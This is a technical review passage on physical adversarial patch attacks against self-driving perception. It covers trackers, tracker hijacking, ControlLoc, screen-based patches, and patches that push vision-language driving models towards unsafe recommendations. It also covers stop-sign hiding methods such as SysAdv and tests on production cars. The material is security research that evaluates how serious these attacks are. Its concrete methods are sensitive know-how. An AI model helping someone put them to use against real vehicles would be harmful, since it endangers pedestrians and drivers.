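Two hypothetical clips each have 60 frames and six detections of a stop sign. In clip A, the detections are consecutive, in frames 28 to 33. In clip B, they occur every ten frames, from frame 5 to frame 55. The tracker uses H = 3. In the rows with an existing track, the track's last match came just before the clip begins.

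| | Clip A (block) | Clip B (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Frame success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Longest run of misses | 27 | 9 |
| No track at the start | track from frame 30 | never a track |
| Existing track, R = 60 | kept | kept |
| Existing track, R = 20 | lost at 20, new track at 30, lost again at 53 | kept |
| Existing track, R = 5 | lost at 5, new track at 30, lost again at 38 | lost at 10, never regained |

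Spreading out the six detections is ideal for the attacker if the sign has no track when the clip begins, because the tracker discards them all. If the sign already has a track, the same detections keep that track alive at any R of 10 or more. The outcome therefore depends on what the detector did before the patch took effect. When a patch works only within 10 m, the tracker has usually started a track much earlier, whereas a patch that works from the moment the sign becomes detectable may never face an existing track.

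The table assumes that the tracker can still match the sign after nine misses, and close to the sign this may be false. Take the example camera again, at 50 km/h and with a sign 3 m to the side. Suppose the tracker knows the exact speed at which the sign's box is moving and growing in the image and assumes that both rates stay constant. If the last detection was at 30 m, then ten frames later the predicted box and the true one have an IoU of about 0.8, and the match is easy. If the last detection was at 10 m, the IoU is about 0.02, because the sign moves and grows faster and faster as the car approaches. The tracker then treats the sign as a new object. (A tracker that works in road coordinates would not have this problem with a fixed sign, since the sign does not move on the road.)

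### The odds of a run

Real detections are neither in a neat block nor evenly spaced. A simple estimate treats every frame as an independent draw with detection rate p. Let a_n be the probability that n frames contain no run of three detections. Then a_0 = a_1 = a_2 = 1, a_3 = 1 − p³, and for longer clips

a_n = a_{n−1} − (1 − p)·p³·a_{n−4}

The subtracted term is the probability that the first run of three ends exactly at frame n. For this to happen, the last three frames must be detections, the frame before them must be a miss, and no run of three can have occurred before that miss. The table gives the results for 56 frames, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 26 m. The last column repeats the calculation for runs of six.

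| Detection rate | Frame success rate | No run of 3 | No run of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 33% | 97% |

With H = 3, an attack that would probably succeed will probably fail if its per-frame success rate drops from 90% to 70%, but with H = 6 the same drop hardly matters. Raising H to filter out false detections therefore also makes it easier for an attacker to keep a real object from getting a track.

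The chance of keeping a sign hidden also depends on the number of frames, and therefore on the car's speed. At 10 to 15 m, the stickers of Zhao and colleagues hid a sign from YOLOv3 in 70% of frames. A car at 30 km/h records 18 frames over those 5 m and, under the same assumptions, has a 72% chance of never detecting the sign in three consecutive frames. At 6 km/h it records 90 frames, and the chance falls to 17%. In their road tests, the share of frames in which the sign was hidden was almost the same at both speeds, so that measure would not reveal the difference.

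The weak point of these estimates is the assumption that detections in different frames are independent. At 50 km/h, a car moves only 46 cm between frames, so consecutive pictures are nearly identical. Glare, blur or a passing lorry affects many frames together, and the detection rate changes with distance. As a result, both detections and misses cluster. If the detector finds nothing in the first 50 frames and then has a 93% chance in each of the last six, the average detection rate is still 10%, but the chance of three detections in a row is 97%, compared with 5% for independent frames. Clustering also produces longer runs of misses, which help an attacker who wants an existing track deleted. A tester needs the frame-by-frame record to predict what a tracker will do.

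### The 98% requirement

Jia and colleagues used the deletion rule to argue that earlier patch attacks were less of a threat than they seemed. With R = 60, an attack that only makes an object vanish must fool the detector in 60 consecutive frames. Fooling it in 59 of 60 (98.3%) still leaves one detection, which resets the count. They concluded that such "blind" attacks need a success rate of over 98% to affect the tracker, and that no published attack came close. The figure has become a standard citation. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), for example, repeat it in *ControlLoc* as a general requirement for attacks on detection.

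Keeping an object hidden requires an unbroken run of missed detections, which a high average miss rate does not guarantee. If frames were independent and each had a 98.3% chance of a miss, the chance of 60 misses in a row would be only 36%. An attack with a much lower average over a whole drive may still produce one very long run if its misses are clustered. P3A's run of 69 misses would have exceeded R = 60, but only because the car was moving at 7 km/h.

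The requirement applies only to an object that already has a track. At H = 6, a patch with 70% frame success has a good chance of preventing a track from forming, provided it works from the first frame in which the object is detectable. At R = 5, the smaller setting that Jia and colleagues tested, the tracker deletes an existing track after five misses.

Their experiment does support the narrower claim. They reproduced an earlier patch attack that only erases the object, and applied it to recorded driving videos for varying numbers of frames. When the attack lasted fewer than R frames, it succeeded in at most about 25% of cases. It succeeded when the car changed direction while the object was missing, so the object reappeared too far from its predicted position.

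### Fixed patterns and screens

For an object to be missed over many consecutive frames, a printed patch has to work from every viewpoint along the car's path. Expectation over transformation, nested patches and the full-distance attack of Cheng and colleagues are all attempts to do this with one fixed pattern. An attacker with a screen can switch patterns instead, but must know where the camera is.

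Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, attached flat screens to a parked car in an underground car park. They moved around the car, filming it with a phone from 4 m away, and counted the frames in which YOLOv2 did not detect a car. They computed patterns for different ranges of viewing angle and switched between them by hand to stand in for a sensor that would locate the camera. The table gives the best result from three versions of the loss for each number of patterns.

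| Patterns | From the back | From the left side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 12% |
| 3 | 64% | not tested |
| 4 | 52% | not tested |

The success rate of up to 90% of frames that the paper's abstract gives for a dynamic patch comes from the side view, with a single pattern that never changed. From the back, the best result with two alternating patterns was 7 points higher than the best with one, but the effect of adding a pattern depended on the loss. A second pattern raised success from 62% to 81% with a loss based on class scores alone, but lowered it from 74% to 68% with the loss that multiplies class score by objectness. The decline may have occurred because the 471 training pictures were split between the patterns, leaving fewer for each.

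Adding a second screen helped much more than adding a second pattern. With one fixed pattern per screen and the same loss, success rose from 43% with a screen on the back to 74% with another on the side. At least one screen was then visible to the camera from most angles. Combining the best settings gave 80% success over a 90-degree sweep. In some of these successes, the detector labelled the car a bus or a truck, which would make little difference to another driver. Hoory and colleagues therefore computed patterns to prevent any vehicle label, and these worked in 72% of frames over the same sweep.

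All the filming was done at 4 m, so the experiment tested changes in angle but not in apparent size. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chahe, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also varied the distance. It used two small robot cars at a model crossroads. One had a seven-inch screen on its side, and the other had a camera and a YOLOv5 detector trained on the crossroads' traffic signs. The screen showed a patch meant to make the detector mislabel a nearby sign as a stop sign, without the patch touching that sign.

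Both cars could move, so the patch and the sign kept shifting relative to each other in the camera's view. Chahe and colleagues recorded the positions with lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, sorted the recorded frames into near, middle and far groups, and computed one pattern for each. They compared switching between these three with a single pattern computed for all distances, shown on the screen or printed. About 1,000 frames for each sign gave these success rates:

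| Original sign | Switching on screen | Fixed on screen | Printed | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9% | 30.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Turn | 27.4% | 22.1% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 18.0% | 15.2% | 2.0% | 0% |

Switching added between 3 and 10 points, while using a screen instead of paper added between 13 and 29. Most of the benefit in this test came from the screen's light or from how the patterns were prepared for it. Chahe and colleagues trained a small network to imitate how the camera records the screen's colours and contrast, and used it to compute the patterns. Without that network, the patterns still worked in simulation, but their success on the real screen fell to zero.

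The switching patterns also worked over a wider range of distances than the fixed one. In the best result, about 60% of frames still had no false stop sign, and the paper doesn't report how many frames in a row the attack succeeded. Neither study shows that switching sustains an attack longer than a good fixed pattern would.

### Moving the track

An attacker can also exploit the tracker's motion estimate, so that the patch only has to fool the detector for a few frames. Jia and colleagues call this tracker hijacking. The patch makes the detector replace the object's true box with a similar one slightly to one side. Because the false box still overlaps the existing track, the tracker matches the two and updates its motion estimate as if the object had started to move sideways. When the patch stops working, the track is moving away from the object.

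A simplified example shows why a few frames are enough. Suppose a car's box is 100 pixels wide and stays in the same place in the image, and the tracker accepts a match if the IoU is at least 0.3. A box of the same size shifted sideways by d pixels has an IoU of (100 − d) / (100 + d) with the original, so the tracker accepts a shift of 50 pixels, which gives 0.33. Suppose the filter corrects its position estimate by half the difference between the measured and predicted positions, and its velocity estimate by 0.3 of that difference per frame.

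After one false box, the estimated position is 25 pixels off and the track is moving at 15 pixels per frame, so the next prediction is 40 pixels off. If the true box returns in that frame, its IoU with the prediction is 0.43 and the tracker recovers. If a second false box appears 50 pixels beyond the prediction instead, the following prediction is 95 pixels off. The true box's IoU with that prediction is 0.03, too low for the tracker to match them.

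The tracker's safeguards now prolong the error. The hijacked track continues along its false path for up to R frames, while the real object, which the detector detects again, gets a new track only after H frames. At the recommended settings, the false track lasts up to two seconds and the real object goes untracked for a fifth of a second. Three attacked frames in a ten-second video are enough to make the tracker lose the car, even though the frame success rate is only 1% and the longest run is three frames.

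Jia and colleagues simulated two uses of the attack: making a parked car seem to pull out in front of the approaching car ("move-in") and making a car ahead seem to leave the lane ("move-out"). They tested both against the YOLOv3 detector on 20 clips, chosen from a random sample of 100 in a public driving collection. On average, the attack needed two to three frames. With three, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most about 25% for erasing the object. One frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much measurement error the Kalman filter was set to expect. Move-in took fewer frames than move-out because a parked car already drifts towards the edge of the image as the camera passes, so a false movement towards the centre departs more from its previous path.

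Jia and colleagues altered the recorded frames digitally for this test and left physical patches to future work. Ma and colleagues make the stronger objection that the evaluation set the false boxes' positions by hand instead of obtaining them by running a detector on frames containing a patch. If so, the result of nearly 100% shows how easily a tracker fails once the detector makes exactly the errors the attack needs, but it is little evidence of whether a patch can cause those errors. When Ma and colleagues generated patches with the method in Jia and colleagues' appendix, about 21% of digital attacks succeeded.

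Zhou and colleagues add that hijacking is awkward to use against many objects at once and works poorly against trackers without a Kalman filter. Their own attack erases each true box and surrounds its place with several false ones, which compete for the track. In pedestrian videos, the tracker assigned many people new identities after one or two altered frames. However, the attack makes faint changes to the whole image, so it is not a patch. An identity switch is also milder than a missing track, since the tracker may still be following the person and have lost only the link to their past movement.

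### ControlLoc

*ControlLoc* is a method for producing the false box with a patch on the back of a real car. In digital tests, Ma and colleagues combined four detectors with four trackers and used clips from two driving datasets. The attack succeeded in 98.1% of cases on average, and successful attacks needed an average of 2.8 frames. The patches covered about 12% of the target vehicle's area in the image. Apollo's tracker was the most resistant but still failed in 96.9% of cases. Patches in a position chosen by the method succeeded in 85% of cases, compared with 20% for patches of the same size in random positions on the rear.

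For the physical test, a 32-inch monitor at the back of the car played an ordinary advertisement with a few adversarial frames inserted. One frame displaced the car's bounding box, and three more hid the car from the detector. A printed patch cannot first move a box and then suppress it. In the simplified example above, one false box was not enough because the true box returned immediately. When the car is then hidden for three frames, the track's error grows from 40 to 85 pixels, and the returning box no longer matches the track.

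Ma and colleagues filmed 360 videos from an approaching car, five for each combination of four lateral positions of the car, six backgrounds and three kinds of light. They used Apollo's detector and tracker, and a camera with the same settings as Apollo's.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All videos | 79% |
| Cloudy day | 87% |
| Sunny day | 77% |
| Night | 73% |
| Parked car seems to move in | 87% |
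| Car ahead seems to move out | 71% |

Patches made with Jia and colleagues' published method, shown on the same monitor, never succeeded. This control makes it unlikely that the monitor's light or flickering content alone upset the tracker. Ma and colleagues attribute the better results under cloud to sunlight making the picture on the monitor look dimmer and darkness causing glare.

The 79% is therefore good evidence that a physical display can hijack a real tracker when conditions favour the attacker. The attacker knew the detector's architecture and parameters, but the only thing they needed to know about the tracker was its rule for accepting a match. An attack counted as successful if the true box matched no existing track when the attack ended, so the 79% does not measure how long the car stayed without a track. Ma and colleagues also fed hijacked tracks into a driving simulator. Collisions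 or needless emergency stops followed in 77.5% of runs according to their results section, but 84.4% according to their introduction and conclusion.

Thirteen of the 15 best trackers with public code on MOT17, a standard tracking benchmark, create and delete tracks in the way that hijacking exploits. But Ma and colleagues did not test any commercial driving systems, and they cite earlier research in which adversarial attacks had only limited effects on such systems.

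### Vision-language driving models

Some newer experimental systems have no separate tracker of this kind. Vision-language driving models, for example, take camera images and produce text, such as a description of the scene and a recommendation to brake. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA driving simulator. In one scenario, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing. In the other, a patch on a motorway billboard was meant to make it recommend turning right, into a concrete barrier.

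They define persistence as the average length of the longest run of successes, which is the second measure in the list above applied to unsafe recommendations instead of missed objects. Persistence was between 6.2 and 7.8 consecutive frames, and the models made unsafe recommendations in 73.5 to 76% of all frames, compared with a baseline of 4 to 6%. The frames were half a second apart, so a run of seven spans three seconds. Video at 30 frames per second would have another 14 frames between each pair, and the models' answers to those are unknown.

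The longest runs, averaging 7.8 frames, came from LeapVAD on the motorway, but they are hard to reconcile with the set-up. Eight frames at half-second intervals take 3.5 seconds, in which a car at the stated 85 km/h covers 83 m, but the billboard became visible at about 80 m. Either the car was slower than stated, the intervals were shorter than stated, or the attack succeeded in practically every frame after the billboard came into view.

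A model can detect an object and still make an unsafe recommendation. Under attack, the pedestrian still appeared in 48% of LeapVAD's descriptions, down from 95%, and in 21% of Dolphins' descriptions, down from 92%. Counting only missed objects would therefore understate the attack's effect on these models.

The same group also tested patches computed for one model on the other models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), these transferred patches steered the output in 64.7 to 79.4% of frames, compared with 78.5 to 89.1% for patches used on their original model. These frame success rates don't show how long each failure lasted, since a rate of 65% could come from one long failure or many short ones, but the paper presents them as evidence of sustained influence.

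## From missed frames to a missed stop

A frame success rate measures how often a patch fools the detector, but the danger to people depends on how the car moves. A car runs a stop sign only if its software fails to react while there is still room to brake. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a study of pedestrians in adversarial T-shirts, distinguishes model-level tests, which evaluate the detector's output without considering steering or braking, from system-level tests, which evaluate whether the detector's failure makes the car itself malfunction.

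### The range that matters

A car at speed v that slows down at a constant rate a needs this distance to stop:

d_min = v² / (2a)

If the car is closer to the stop line than d_min when it first detects the sign, it will cross the line however hard it brakes. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses d_min as the near end of the range in which hiding a stop sign matters. The far end, d_max, is the distance at which the detector starts to find the sign without a patch, because a patch cannot hide a sign that the detector would miss anyway.

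The table applies the formula to the speeds and the two braking rates that Wang and colleagues tested.

| Speed | Hard braking, 6.0 m/s² | Gentle braking, 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 20 m | 36 m |

Wang and colleagues give braking distances of about 15 m at 30 mph and 20 m at 35 mph, which match hard braking with no delay. If the tracker needs four consecutive detections at 30 frames per second to confirm the sign, a car at 30 mph travels another 1.8 m in that time, so the first detection has to come at least about 17 m before the stopping point.

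Many published attacks succeeded at distances shorter than the car's braking distance. Eykholt and colleagues filmed their stickered sign from 30 feet (9 m) away and closer, which is too close for a car at 25 mph to stop. Cao and colleagues recorded an unbroken run of misses within 4 m of a pedestrian. That is also too close to stop at any of the three speeds, but at the 7 km/h they drove, the braking distance is about 0.3 m. The same patch may therefore matter more in a car park than on a street.

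Braking too late to stop at the line still slows the car. A car at 30 mph that starts to brake hard 10 m before the line crosses it at about 17 mph, which could make a large difference to anyone on the crossing. A test that records only whether the car crossed the line misses this reduction in speed.

### Five attacks on a simulated drive

Wang and colleagues tested three attacks on four detectors, in five pairings. They reproduced RP2, the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues, against YOLOv2. They used images supplied by Zhao and colleagues for the hiding attack on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. They also reproduced FTE, a 2022 attack on traffic sign recognition, against YOLOv3 and YOLOv5.

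Wang and colleagues printed the signs at full size and filmed them with a phone on a real road. The camera moved along the lane with the sign at the roadside, whereas in earlier studies it had usually moved straight towards the sign. They divided the approach from 45 m to 4 m into nine stretches and measured each detector's detection rate in every stretch, using at least 400 frames per rate.

The driving took place in SVL, a simulator built for testing self-driving software. The simulated car had a tracker with a Kalman filter, a planner from Baidu Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In each frame, the simulator supplied the sign's true box, and the program randomly dropped it with a probability equal to the detector's miss rate in frames filmed at the same distance from the sign. For example, if the detector had missed the sign in 60% of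 those frames, the box had a 60% chance of being dropped. A run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line. Each combination of attack, detector and speed had ten runs.

None of the attacks caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although RP2's frame success rate averaged 71.2%. The next table compares miss rates, calculated from the published detection rates, for attacked signs and the clean sign. The averages weight the nine stretches equally, as the 71.2% does.

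| Attack and detector | Clean sign missed | Attacked sign missed | Attacked sign detected at 15–20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 66% | 71% | 35% |
| Zhao and colleagues, YOLOv3 | 44% | 53% | 90% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 44% | 53% | 87% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 26% | 41% | 99.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | 0% | 5% | 100% |

The 71.2% is a poor measure of RP2's effect. Even the clean sign would have scored 66%, because YOLOv2 never detected it beyond 20 m. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLOv2 detected the stickered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

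The other pairings explain the lack of violations better. With Zhao and colleagues' stickers, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 m. A car at 30 mph records about 11 frames over those 5 m, so the detector finds the sign in about ten of them. The tracker establishes a track before the car reaches the braking distance, and the car stops. The stickers worked in earlier frames, when YOLOv3 was starting to miss the clean sign too.

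### How far the result reaches

The claim covers only cases in which the car stopped for the clean sign. In their later comparison, Wang and colleagues therefore left out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. If a detector cannot detect a sign until the car is 20 m away, a car traveling at 35 mph has almost no room to react, with or without a patch.

Each combination also had only ten runs. An attack that succeeds on one approach in ten would cause no violations in ten runs 35% of the time.

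Dropping detections at random removes the clustering of real misses, and using the simulator's true boxes removes position errors from the tracker's input. Both simplifications could make an attack look weaker than it is. They hardly affect the conclusion for YOLOv3 at 30 mph. Even if all the misses at 15 to 20 m came in one block, the block would last only a frame or so. The simplifications matter more when the detection rate just before the braking distance is around one half, because the outcome then depends on how the detections are distributed across frames.

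Zhao and colleagues reported that their stickers hid a sign from YOLOv3 in 70% of frames at 10 to 15 m, but when Wang and colleagues reproduced the sign and filmed it, the stickers never hid it at that distance. Wang and colleagues made the sign from several printed sheets, filmed from the lane, and may have used a YOLOv3 with different weights. They acknowledge that a difference between trained models could explain the very low success on Faster R-CNN. The Faster R-CNN result is therefore closer to a failed transfer than to a failed white-box attack.

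Their check on RP2 suggests that the camera's path is another cause. In the original outdoor set-up, from 0 to 30 feet, the reproduced stickers worked in 61.0% of frames, close to the 63.5% that Eykholt and colleagues reported. In the roadside videos, they worked in 42% of frames at 4 to 5 m and only 10% at 5 to 10 m. Much of the original success must have come from the camera heading straight for the sign or from frames in the last 4 m, which the roadside videos leave out.

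Even in the simulator, the lack of violations depends on how hard the car brakes. Wang and colleagues tested FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with different braking rates and tracker settings. With hard braking, the original patch again caused no violations. With gentle braking, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Some of these violations may be due to the detector rather than the patch. Stopping gently from 35 mph takes about 36 m, and beyond 35 m YOLOv5 detected the clean sign in at most a quarter of frames. The published comparison includes no clean-sign runs with gentle braking.

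*On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*, which the same group presented as a poster in 2022, had already reported the lack of violations for RP2 and FTE. The poster describes early results from the same line of work, so it is not independent confirmation. The 2023 experiment used real videos but did not test the camera and car in a closed loop, since no patched sign was placed in front of a car that could brake for it.

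### Choosing sizes for an approach

Wang and colleagues blame two faults in how attackers apply expectation over transformation. Attackers draw the sign's size in pixels uniformly from a range, although sizes are not uniformly distributed in video from a moving car. They also choose that range without considering where the car has to react.

The first fault follows from the camera formula s = fH/Z, which gives a sign's height in pixels at distance Z. A car at constant speed v whose camera takes η frames per second records η/v frames for every metre of road. Over the last few metres, the sign's size changes quickly, so those frames spread over many sizes. Far away, many frames show nearly the same size. Solving for distance gives Z = fH/s, and a small change in s corresponds to a change in distance of fH/s² times that amount. The number of frames per pixel of size is therefore

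n(s) = (η/v) · fH / s²

Speed and frame rate change the number of frames but not the shape of the distribution, which is proportional to 1/s².

In the earlier example, the sign grows from 19 to 75 pixels high as the car approaches from 40 to 10 m. Half of the frames come from beyond 25 m, where the sign is less than 30 pixels high. Sampling uniformly over pixel height would give those sizes only 20% of the training views, because (30 − 18.75) / (75 − 18.75) = 0.20.

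To check this, Wang and colleagues recorded the sign's size over 30 simulated drives at 25 mph and compared it with 30,000 draws from the FTE sampling procedure. The recorded sizes followed the 1/s² curve closely, while the draws were uniform.

They demonstrated the second fault by training RP2 on two size ranges, 30 to 100 pixels and 30 to 416 pixels, and testing both patches in simulation.

| Distance | Trained on 30–100 px | Trained on 30–416 px |
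|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 7% | 99% |
| 5–10 m | 37% | 6% |
| 10–15 m | 68% | 0% |
| 15–20 m | 81% | 1% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 59% |

The wide range produced a patch that worked almost perfectly in the last metre, where it could not affect the stop, and hardly at all between 5 and 20 m. Cheng and colleagues later described a similar conflict between near and far views.

### What the correction changed

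The corrected method, SysAdv, replaces uniform sampling with a list of sizes s_1 to s_N, each with the probability

p(s_i) = (1/s_i²) / Σ_k (1/s_k²)

It also limits the list to sizes the camera sees between d_max and d_min. Wang and colleagues found these sizes by projecting the corners of a sign into images from a public driving dataset. The method doesn't change an attack's loss, so it can be added to existing attacks.

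They then printed and filmed new signs and reran the simulation. The table gives the share of runs in which the car passed the stop line.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Sizes only | Range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
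| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The average violation rate rose from zero to 72%, which is the gain of "around 70%" reported in the paper's abstract. The 10% rate at 25 mph required an extra penalty for roughness, and without it the rate at that speed was also zero.

The patch worked better against faster cars. At 35 mph, it only has to hide the sign beyond about 20 m, but at 25 mph it has to keep working down to about 10 m, where the detector is hardest to fool. On YOLOv5, the corrected patch hid the sign in 93% of frames at 20 to 25 m and in 4% at 10 to 15 m.

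Correcting the sizes alone had no effect in four of the six cases. The 1/s² rule gives more weight to distant views, where the detectors often missed even the clean sign. The rule is right for maximizing the frame success rate over an approach at constant speed, but a violation depends more on frames missed just before the braking distance than on those missed at 40 m. The two corrections together had their largest effect in that stretch. For FTE on YOLOv3, success at 15 to 20 m rose from 13% to 94%.

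Wang and colleagues also applied the corrections to an older adversarial T-shirt, placing the patch digitally in recorded video. The original shirt caused collisions with the pedestrian in 47% of simulated runs on average, and the corrected one in 82%. The finding that earlier attacks had no system-level effect therefore holds for the stop signs tested but not for pedestrians, although the comparison includes no runs with an ordinary shirt.

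The shirt is also the clearest evidence that average frame success can mislead. On YOLOv5, average success over the nine stretches was 53% for the original shirt and 56% for the corrected one, but collisions, averaged over the three speeds, rose from 23% to 80%. The corrected shirt was weaker than the original beyond 35 m, but at 10 to 15 m it hid its wearer in 62% of frames, compared with 17% for the original.

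### Later tests in simulators

Some newer studies measure the drive directly. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) lets complete driving agents steer through scenes in the CARLA simulator that contain a patch, and records lane infractions, departures from the route and how much of the route the car completes. One of its two attack goals is to stop the car. For agents that output a list of waypoints (x_i, y_i), with the car at (0, 0), its loss is the sum of the squared distances to those points:

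A = Σ ‖(x_i, y_i)‖²

A small sum means that the agent plans to stay close to where it is. The attack therefore optimises the planned movement directly, without assuming that a detector error will produce that movement.

A simulator test is system-level only if a car responds to what the detector outputs. For the AdvAD attack, Zhu and colleagues placed patches on the sides and backs of trucks in CARLA, collected pictures from several viewpoints and ran a detector on them. The simulator supplied realistic images, but no car acted on the detector's output. *Dynamic Deception* tests both the detector and the driving system. Its system-level test checks whether the car changes its movement and comes to a complete stop.

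### Real signs in street photographs

A simulated drive is only as realistic as the detection rates fed into it, and Wang and colleagues filmed only one road, in sunshine. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from 14,651 real signs in street photographs from around the world. Hingun and colleagues worked out each sign's position, angle, brightness and contrast, and used these to draw a patch onto it realistically. They checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without printed patches.

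The attacker had full access to the detector and computed one patch for each type of sign from five images. The table gives the share of signs that each detector missed or put in the wrong class.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 19% | 14% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15% | 34% | 32% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22% | 43% | 35% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50% | 73% | 63% |

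Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less of a threat than researchers had believed, since the small patch raised the error rate by only 11 to 18 percentage points. Attacks with the two smaller sizes failed on most signs, but the largest size caused errors on at least half of them. The main results don't include a comparison with blank patches of the same size, so part of each increase may come from covering the sign.

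They say the largest size is close to what Eykholt and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used, which would explain those higher success rates. The match seems loose for Zhao and colleagues, whose stickers covered 20 to 25% of the sign. On a 36-inch stop sign, two 10 × 20 inch patches cover about 37%, and one covers about 19%.

YOLOF predicts from a single feature map, so comparing it with other detectors is a rough test of whether using several maps protects a detector. The small patch raised YOLOF's error rate by 15 points, compared with 11 for Faster R-CNN and 18 for DINO, a transformer detector. These detectors differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive, but it provides no evidence that using a single map makes a detector much easier to attack.

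Hingun and colleagues also used a simpler version of the benchmark, with 11 sign classes, to compare real signs with the usual laboratory substitute, a clean drawing of a sign pasted onto a background. The small patch succeeded on 73% of synthetic signs and 39% of real ones with Faster R-CNN, and on 89% and 39% with YOLOF. Lighting accounted for much of the gap. When they left out the lighting adjustment, success on real signs rose by 14 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF.

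(The paper's text puts the increase in errors from the small patch in this simpler version at 8 to 12 points, but its own table shows 23 to 32.)

Training on patched images made some detectors much more resistant to patches. After this training, the small patch raised Faster R-CNN's error rate only from 3.1% to 3.8%, but YOLOF still failed on 58% of signs with the largest patches. DINO did better with patches than without them, and Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfit to the training patches.

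REAP uses photographs of separate scenes, so it cannot show whether a car would have stopped. It does show that a frame success rate measured on synthetic signs may be far too high, even before accounting for tracking or braking distance.

### Production cars

Tests on production cars go back at least to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The attack subtly altered the whole sign instead of using a patch. Later tests of commercial systems also covered one vehicle model each, sometimes an unnamed one.

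Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs against four production car models. They computed RP2, FTE and the attacks of Zhao and colleagues on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tried them on the cars, so every test depended on the attacks transferring to the cars' own recognition systems. According to the study's project page, *commercial tsr test*, they ran the tests on sunny afternoons, and the tested systems made up at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023.

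Of the 30 combinations tested, 28 had no effect. The other two worked every time, which gives an overall success rate of 6.67%. A patch from an academic paper can therefore reliably defeat a particular production system, but success on one model is weak evidence that the patch will work on another.

Part of the explanation may be how these systems store detected signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly use what they call spatial memorization, keeping a detected sign in memory until the car no longer needs to react to it, for example because the car has driven past. The trackers described earlier typically drop a lost object after two seconds or less, which gives a hiding attack a chance to erase a sign that the car has already detected. Spatial memorization removes most of that chance.

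The effect on the two kinds of attack is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose one detection is enough to put a sign in memory, the attack works in each frame with probability q, and the n frames are independent. Then

hiding succeeds with probability qⁿ
appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A hiding attack has to work in every frame, while an appearing attack has to work in only one. If each frame succeeds independently with probability q, hiding succeeds over n frames with probability qⁿ and appearing with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Since qⁿ ≤ q ≤ 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, hiding is never easier than appearing at the same frame success rate. With q = 0.9 and 20 frames, hiding succeeds 12% of the time and appearing practically always. Wang, Xie and colleagues propose success measures that take the memory into account, and report that the two kinds of attack differ by 93.8 points or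 more in some cases. They also find that ordinary frame-based measures can be wrong by about 50 points.

The same formula roughly estimates how well the corrected stop-sign patches would work against such a memory. The estimates below use the filmed success rates from d_max down to the hard-braking distance, at 30 frames per second.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations in simulation | Estimate with sign memory |
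|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 100% | 18% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 100% | 47% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 80% | under 1% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 100% | 51% |

A real system probably needs more than one detection before it confirms a sign, and real misses occur in clusters, so the true figures would be higher. But a good part of the 72% average seems to depend on a tracker that discards brief detections or drops a sign soon after detections stop.

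The production tests were limited to three runs per combination at 5 mph, and Wang, Xie and colleagues judged success by the sign shown on the dashboard, not by braking. At 30 frames per second, a car at 5 mph records about 470 frames between 40 and 5 m from a sign, compared with 78 at 30 mph. If one detection is enough, the slow approach gives the system six times as many chances to detect a hidden sign, so the tests may understate what a hiding attack could do at normal speed. They also cannot separate the effect of memory from that of poor transfer.

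An appearing attack has done much better on production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes using an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti but that detectors classify as a chosen sign. In physical tests across distances, angles and lighting, the patterns succeeded in 83.3% of cases on average, nearly five times the rate for Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack. In tests on two production vehicles with two types of sign, they succeeded in 97% of cases.

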